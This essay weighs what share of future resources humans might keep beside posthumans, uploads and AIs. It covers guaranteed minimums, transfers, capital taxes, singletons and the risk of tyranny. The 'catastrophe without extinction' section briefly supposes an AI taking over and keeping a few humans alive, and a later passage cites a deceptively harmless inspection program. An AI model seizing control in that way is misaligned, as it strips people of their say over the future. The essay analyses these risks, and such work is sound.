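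Sixteen years after *The Future of Human Evolution* first appeared, Bostrom here recommends leaving humans with one part in 10,000. This compromise would have looked like a disaster if he had judged it by humans' share, or even by the holdings that humans alone could attain. He can recommend it consistently because super-beneficiaries are conscious and live good lives, so they count as eudaemonic agents themselves. If unconscious fitness-maximizers held the other 99.99 percent instead, humans would have the same share and might be just as comfortable, but on a total view nearly all the value would be gone.

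A share of 0.01 percent might also be generous. If there were a billion digital minds for every human, an equal division would leave humans with a billionth of the total, and 0.01 percent is 100,000 times that. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an equal basic income for everyone, digital minds included, could fall below what a human needs to survive. To defend special treatment for humans, they compare it with the support societies already give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think such an arrangement could be defensible as a compromise, even if it isn't ideal in theory. But they warn that people have justified oppression with similar arguments for favoring their own group.

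### Futures with many owners

Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy. If it were true, the exact human share would hardly matter, because a civilization that did reasonably well would eventually do almost as well as possible, and any other civilization would be worth close to nothing.

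*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that Dichotomy is probably false, partly because different groups may divide space among themselves. Suppose a group with the best possible values gets 30 percent of the galaxies and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. On the linear function, the future is then about 30 percent as good as it could have been. Whatever the group's share, one more percentage point of the galaxies would make the future about 1 percentage point better. Share is a good measure here because the number of galaxies is fixed, and this group could have had each galaxy that goes to another group.

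Other divisions leave everyone with nearly all they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* imagines a majority that wants a common-sense utopia and a minority that wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority. The majority would have only one 20-billionth of the galaxies but a nearly perfect future by its own standards, and the minority would also be very nearly satisfied.

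This works because the majority's wants are limited. If two groups both value resources linearly and want different things, they may have little to trade. Forethought's example is two people who both value worship but believe in different gods. If they split the universe equally, each gets about half of what he wants. Two groups might do better if the same resources could serve both their aims. For example, if one values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could create beings who have both. A group could also try to get more by threatening to create things that another group hates, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the value of a divided future.

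Ownership shares also don't determine how owners use what they own. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself or with something that everyone values. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of copies of himself at 1, and any galaxy devoted to the shared good at 0.001. If he alone switches to the shared good, he gives up 1 and gets back 0.001. If all million switch, each gets 1,000, so the future is a thousand times better by everyone's own standards even though no one's share has changed.

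MacAskill uses rough numbers to compare the loss from falling short with the loss from dying out. He supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that futures in which it survives are on average 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would then add 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 80 percent of 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

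The result depends heavily on the 10 percent. If value levels off early, surviving futures might on average be 95 percent as good as the best. Making survival certain would then add 19 percent, while perfecting the surviving futures would add only 4 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think value probably doesn't level off early, but someone content with a common-sense utopia should worry much more about absolute extinction than about a small share.

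### When more resources do harm

So far, we have assumed that more holdings never make a future worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt this. Some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about preventing suffering, would consider settling any other stars a catastrophe. They might prefer the Homestead for that reason, regardless of who owned what.

Suffering can also make a larger future worse on the bounded function. Suppose one unit in every 10,000 goes into producing suffering, and each such unit subtracts 1, the most that all good things together can add. The Sliver is then worth 0.90, but the Half is worth 0.50, about the same as the Homestead. If humans held all 10,000 units, the future would be slightly worse than nothing. The best amount is about 306 units. Beyond that, suffering keeps growing at the same rate while the good barely grows.

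This assumes that the value of good things has a ceiling but the badness of suffering does not. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds that asymmetry plausible, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. Under the linear function, size only magnifies the existing balance of good and bad.

Resources may also matter less than how people use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, so a very low score on any of them ruins it. For example, a huge civilization might treat its digital minds badly or be wrong about what makes a life good. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth only about 3 percent of the maximum. If one factor is the amount of resources, securing all the resources sets that factor to 1 but raises the average only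 to about 6 percent.

That model is probably too pessimistic, because people wise enough to get one of these things right are more likely to get the others right. But it still suggests that a eudaemonic group with a small share and good judgment could create more value than one with a large share and poor judgment.

### Catastrophe without extinction

According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom defines an *existential catastrophe* as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Humans could survive such a catastrophe. An AI might take over and create a future of almost no value, but keep some humans alive, as humans have kept giant pandas alive.

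A small human share would therefore count as an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and most of the value that could have existed were missing. The lost potential belongs to all intelligent life from Earth, including posthumans, so there would be no existential catastrophe if conscious posthumans with good lives held the other 99.99 percent. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, similarly says that another species or AI could replace humanity without a catastrophe if it was also intelligent and sentient. She adds that even an AI without feelings might avoid one by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives.

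Greaves considers defining a catastrophe by the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and suggests that 90 percent or 50 percent would be a reasonable threshold. Suppose first that we measure the loss against what was attainable, and that whoever holds the rest creates nothing of value. The Sliver then loses 99 percent on the linear function, which makes it a catastrophe by either threshold, but only 9 percent on the bounded function, which is below both.

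But Greaves measures the loss against what people could have expected before the event, and that can change the answer. Suppose everyone already thought there was a 99 percent chance of the Sliver and a 1 percent chance of the Half. The expected total would be 149 units, and the Sliver's arrival would reduce it to 100, a loss of only about a third. Even on the linear function, the Sliver would then not count as a catastrophe, because everyone already thought it was almost certain.

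A gradual decline can destroy most of the future's expected value without any single setback coming close to either threshold. If a hundred setbacks each cut expected value by 3 percent, about 95 percent is gone. One of Greaves's definitions avoids this problem by comparing two dates instead of looking at one event. It uses objective chances rather than anyone's beliefs, so it could also count a loss that nobody had noticed. But if competition had made the decline nearly certain from the start, expected value would not drop much between the two dates. To count that case, we would have to go back to comparing the future with the best that people could have achieved.

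Someone with a total view can reasonably put the Sliver and extinction in the same category, because the Sliver loses 99 percent of the attainable value and extinction loses all of it. The people alive at the time would see a much bigger difference, because extinction would kill them, while in the Sliver they would have ten times as much as if they had owned the whole Homestead.

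## What would each test have us do?

Preventing absolute extinction requires much weaker policies than ensuring that humans keep a tenth of everything. Someone who cares about attainable holdings will worry most about resources that nobody owns yet.

| Aim | Main measures | When they matter | Posthumans who grow fast and enlarge the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent absolute extinction | Guaranteed minimum, secure property or protected territory | Always, but they take a shrinking part of the total | Harmless if they respect the minimum |
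| Keep a share | Limits on growth, or regular transfers of ownership | For as long as the competition lasts | A threat, because they dilute the human share |
| Get what is attainable | Rules for dividing unclaimed resources | Before anyone claims them | Welcome if humans end up with more |

### A guaranteed minimum

If humans only need to survive in reasonable comfort, posthumans have to give up a fixed amount each year, which becomes a trivial share of their wealth as they grow richer. Suppose posthumans own 1,000 units of resources, their holdings grow by 5 percent a year, and humans need 1 unit a year. In the first year, the payment is 0.1 percent of their holdings. A century later, posthumans own about 145,000 units and the payment is 0.0007 percent. The payment would have to be made in food, energy and shelter, or rise with their prices.

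A protected territory could do the same job without any payments. If a treaty reserved Earth for humans, posthumans would lose only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

Even a guaranteed minimum requires some control over copying if uploads can claim it. Bostrom points out that a welfare program that supported every upload would soon go bankrupt if uploads could copy themselves freely, however fast the economy grew. The program could cover a fixed number of people, or require anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough to support it.

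### Keeping a share

Keeping a share takes more than a fixed payment, because the payment has to grow with posthuman wealth. Let human holdings H grow at rate g and posthuman holdings P at a faster rate r, and suppose a fraction q of posthuman holdings passes to humans each year:

dH/dt = gH + qP

dP/dt = (r − q)P

The human share s then changes at the rate

ds/dt = (1 − s)(q − (r − g)s)

The human share stops changing when s = q/(r − g). If posthuman holdings grow 3 percentage points faster than human holdings, the share settles at q/0.03, so transferring 0.3 percent of posthuman holdings to humans each year sustains a human share of 10 percent. Suppose humans own 10 units and posthumans own 90. The transfer is 0.27 units, which adds 2.7 percent to human holdings and takes 0.3 percent from posthuman holdings. Together, these changes offset the 3-point difference in growth rates.

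Here are some other transfers, assuming that without a transfer human holdings would grow by 2 percent a year and posthuman holdings by 5 percent.

| Yearly transfer from posthuman holdings | Long-run human share | Long-run growth of posthuman holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.03% | 1% | 4.97% |
| 0.3% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 1.5% | 50% | 3.5% |

Even with the 0.3 percent transfer, humans can lose much of the share they start with. If they start with half of everything, their share falls to about 15 percent after a century, compared with 4.7 percent without the transfer, and eventually levels off at 10 percent. Humans must also save what they receive, because if they spend it all, their holdings grow by only 2 percent a year and their share tends to zero.

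The biggest assumption is that someone can measure posthuman holdings and collect the transfer everywhere, forever, even though the payers own nine-tenths of everything. Suppose posthumans with 1 percent of all resources escape the 0.3 percent transfer. Their holdings grow by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grow by 4.7 percent, so they own half of everything after about 1,500 years. If the transfer is 1.5 percent, this takes only about 300 years. A transfer that sustains a larger human share therefore gives evaders a larger advantage.

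A government could instead forbid posthumans to increase their holdings faster than humans do. This would stop the human share from falling, but humans would own no more than they would have without the rule. Only someone who valued share for its own sake, or feared what richer posthumans might do, would have a reason to want the rule.

### Dividing what nobody owns yet

Someone who cares about attainable holdings would work mostly on the rules for claiming space, and start early. Humans might bargain for a tenth of all stars while they still control every rocket, but probably not after posthumans have settled the stars.

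Public finance offers another reason to concentrate on natural resources. Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a tax on machines discourages people from building them, whereas a tax on the rent from something in fixed supply, such as unimproved land or orbital slots for satellites, does not reduce the supply. By the same reasoning, charging posthumans rent for a star would not reduce the number of stars.

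*Capital in the 22nd Century* puts rent from natural resources at about 5 percent of world income today. That share would presumably approach 100 percent as technology stopped improving and machines filled all the available space. If humans kept a tenth of all natural resources, their rents would rise from 0.5 percent of world income toward 10 percent without any yearly transfer of ownership. They would still need someone to enforce their property rights, but they would have no reason to slow posthumans down, since faster-growing tenants could pay more rent.

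### Bans, taxes and a conservation fund

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents: stopping fitness-maximizers from arising, and changing the conditions of competition. He rejects the first as a complete solution because some people alive today would happily copy themselves in large numbers, give up leisure and outsource their mental faculties, and no ethical policy could make them disappear. Laws against building powerful AIs with hostile goals might still help.

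The second approach uses laws and institutions to influence which types thrive. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their thinking to specialized modules, but the ban would also stop the most productive uses. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that do their own thinking.

Suppose an upload who outsources earns $100 a day and one who keeps her mind intact earns $80. If a tenth of uploads keep their minds intact, a $2 tax on each of the others pays for an $18 subsidy, and everyone ends up with $98. If half keep their minds intact, the tax and subsidy are both $10, and everyone ends up with $90. The policy takes little from each outsourcer when it supports only a small minority. It could also exempt agents that leave eudaemonic agents with as much room as before, since Bostrom has no objection to those.

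People who care about eudaemonic agents could also pay voluntarily to preserve them, through what Bostrom calls a conservation fund. But everyone who wants these agents to exist benefits from the fund, whether or not they contribute. Suppose a $100 contribution is worth a tenth of a cent to each of a million people. Together they gain $1,000, but the contributor gets back only a tenth of a cent. If everyone declines to contribute for this reason, the fund stays empty and eudaemonic agents may die out, even though all million people would have preferred to contribute together. A compulsory tax solves this problem within a country, but countries can free-ride on one another too.

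### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

A country that taxes outsourcing will tend to fall behind one that does not. Suppose two countries start equally rich and the tax reduces one country's growth by half a percentage point a year. After 1,000 years, that country has less than 1 percent of their combined wealth. An upload economy might grow so fast that the country's share fell this far within a few years. The country's government might also foresee the decline and abandon the tax immediately, so competition could eliminate eudaemonic activities long before any country conquered another.

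Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a widely shared moral code would count if it included ways to enforce its rules. A singleton could leave most of life alone and intervene only when some development threatened its basic rules.

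Colonies in space would be hard to police from Earth. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that all descendants must share this desire. The safeguards against losing the desire would have to keep improving, because even a small constant chance of loss would add up over many generations. If the chance started at 0.1 percent and halved with every generation, fewer than 0.2 percent of lineages would ever lose the desire. The singleton could also postpone colonization until its safeguards were good enough, but it would have to stop anyone else from leaving before then.

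### Could anything else stop the competition?

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure from determining the future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could ban practices that help a country compete but almost nobody wants. Countries might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from about 15 percent to perhaps 95 percent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would last for only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

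Strong coordination doesn't always need a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved one spot over each day, and policed the system themselves. Countries also agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi describes proposals for countries to deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or to jointly build robots that would enforce it. For posthumans, the deposit would have to grow with what a cheater could gain.

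Jointly built enforcers might also contain hidden flaws. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for a mock nuclear inspection. The winning program looked harmless but could make an object with very little fissile material pass for a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

These examples contradict Bostrom less than they seem to. He counts a stable alliance as a singleton, so coordination strong enough to restrain every major power forever would probably qualify. The exception is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its rivals without governing them. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, whom farmers could not displace until the farmers had ships that could reach the islands. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from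 one another in a similar way.

A defensive advantage protects only what a group already holds. It could prevent the group's absolute extinction while faster rivals claimed everything else and the group's share kept falling. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would suffice is therefore too strong if survival is enough, but much more plausible if humans want to keep a share.

Assadi uses the three conditions to put a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that such a future is inevitable if all three fail. The bound is the chance that no world government forms, times the chance that coordination fails without one, times the chance that defense is weak if both have failed. Someone who gives each condition a 30 percent chance of being met if the earlier ones have failed gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. To get below 5 percent, they would have to give each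 about a 64 percent chance. Almost nobody would have chosen an evolutionary future, which might or might not involve relative extinction.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose a tax of roughly this kind to counter the extreme inequality they expect under full automation. It would apply worldwide, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They are mainly concerned with inequality among people, but a tax on capital would also transfer resources from AIs to humans if AIs owned the capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, observe that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether foreigners or autonomous AIs take the gains from growth.

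Like Trammell and Patel, Growiec and colleagues expect almost all income to go to the owners of capital. Lasting reductions in inequality would then require spreading the ownership of capital, or paying everyone a basic income that rises with capital income. A basic income that bought the same goods every year could keep people alive, but its share of the economy would keep shrinking.

Trammell and Patel would rather redistribute capital than income, because ownership brings power as well as money. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. Around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do. They also consider requiring everyone to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. That would slow fitness-maximizers directly, but it might also make them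 waste resources that someone else could have used, and they could try to pass off investments as spending.

Capital could also leave. Automated factories would need no local workforce, so owners could build them in almost any country, in international waters or in space. In 2010 the United States overcame Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on American payments to banks that did not cooperate. That worked because Switzerland was small. Under full automation, a tax haven could attract enough capital to outgrow the rest of the world combined, and it could then threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel have a tenuous hope that AI could detect cheating quickly and make threats of punishment believable.

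The economist Brian Albrecht raises a different objection in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), arguing that savers can escape even a perfectly coordinated tax by not saving. If savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax and governments take half of all returns, investments must earn 8 percent before tax. They will earn that only once capital has become scarcer, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. The easier it is for machines to replace workers, the more the capital stock shrinks.

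Albrecht's objection is strong while most people still live on wages and most owners are human. It is much weaker when applied to fitness-maximizers, which want only growth and so would not spend more if returns fell. They might still move to avoid the tax.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the best tax rate when an AI owns all the capital, people live entirely on the tax revenue, and only human consumption counts. In the simplest version of their model, the AI spends the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax. The best rate then equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent a year. Suppose the AI's capital starts at 100 units and would grow by 10 percent a year without the tax.

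| Yearly tax on the AI's capital | Human consumption in the first year | Human consumption 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.4 | 67 |
| 8% | 8.8 | 16 |

More patient people should tax less and let the capital grow. The human share of ownership is zero throughout, so anyone who judged the policy by that share would call it a complete failure, though it gives humans a rapidly growing income. (The 4 percent result depends on how people value consumption at different dates. With another common assumption and 20 percent growth, the best rate is about 11 percent.)

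### The dangers of restraint

An institution that could take 0.3 percent of posthuman holdings every year forever could probably also take everything from humans. Bostrom warns that a singleton might reduce some risks but make an oppressive regime more likely to become global and permanent.

Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. Caplan argues that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no foreign rivals to fall behind and no freer countries for its leaders to learn from. It could let science and the economy stagnate, and that might even make it more stable, because preventing all change is easier than identifying the dangerous changes. Assadi also cites Hanson's suggestion that a world government might decay without competition, as firms and legal systems often seem to. Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting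 world government.

Carlsmith compares limits on future competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. He warns that people who favor such limits tend to picture an ideal version, when the real one might be tyrannical or incompetent, or might protect established groups from newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do. Whoever enforced the limits would also have to control selection inside their own institutions, where officials who cared most about power might rise fastest. A civilization that had given up competing might also lose to aliens who had not, though Carlsmith guesses there may be none within reach. He still thinks the best futures would require considerable restraint, at least on agents with locust-like values.

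Restraint might also fail. Assadi measures the problem's tractability by how much a serious effort would reduce the probability of a bad outcome. He suspects the reduction would be small, because the more competition determines the course of history, the less anyone's decisions can change it. His doubt is strongest for plans that require controlling the whole world, and weaker for a protected territory that humans could defend themselves.

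Whether the danger of tyranny is worth accepting depends partly on how much humans gain from extra resources. Suppose humans will own 100 of 10,000 units of resources without a world government and 1,000 with one, but the government has a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroys everything of value. If value is proportional to holdings, the world government is worth 800 on average, against 100 without it. If value levels off according to x/(x + 10), where x is the number of units humans own, the world government is worth about 0.79 on average, against 0.91 without it. In that case, humans should accept it only if the chance of tyranny is below about 8 percent.
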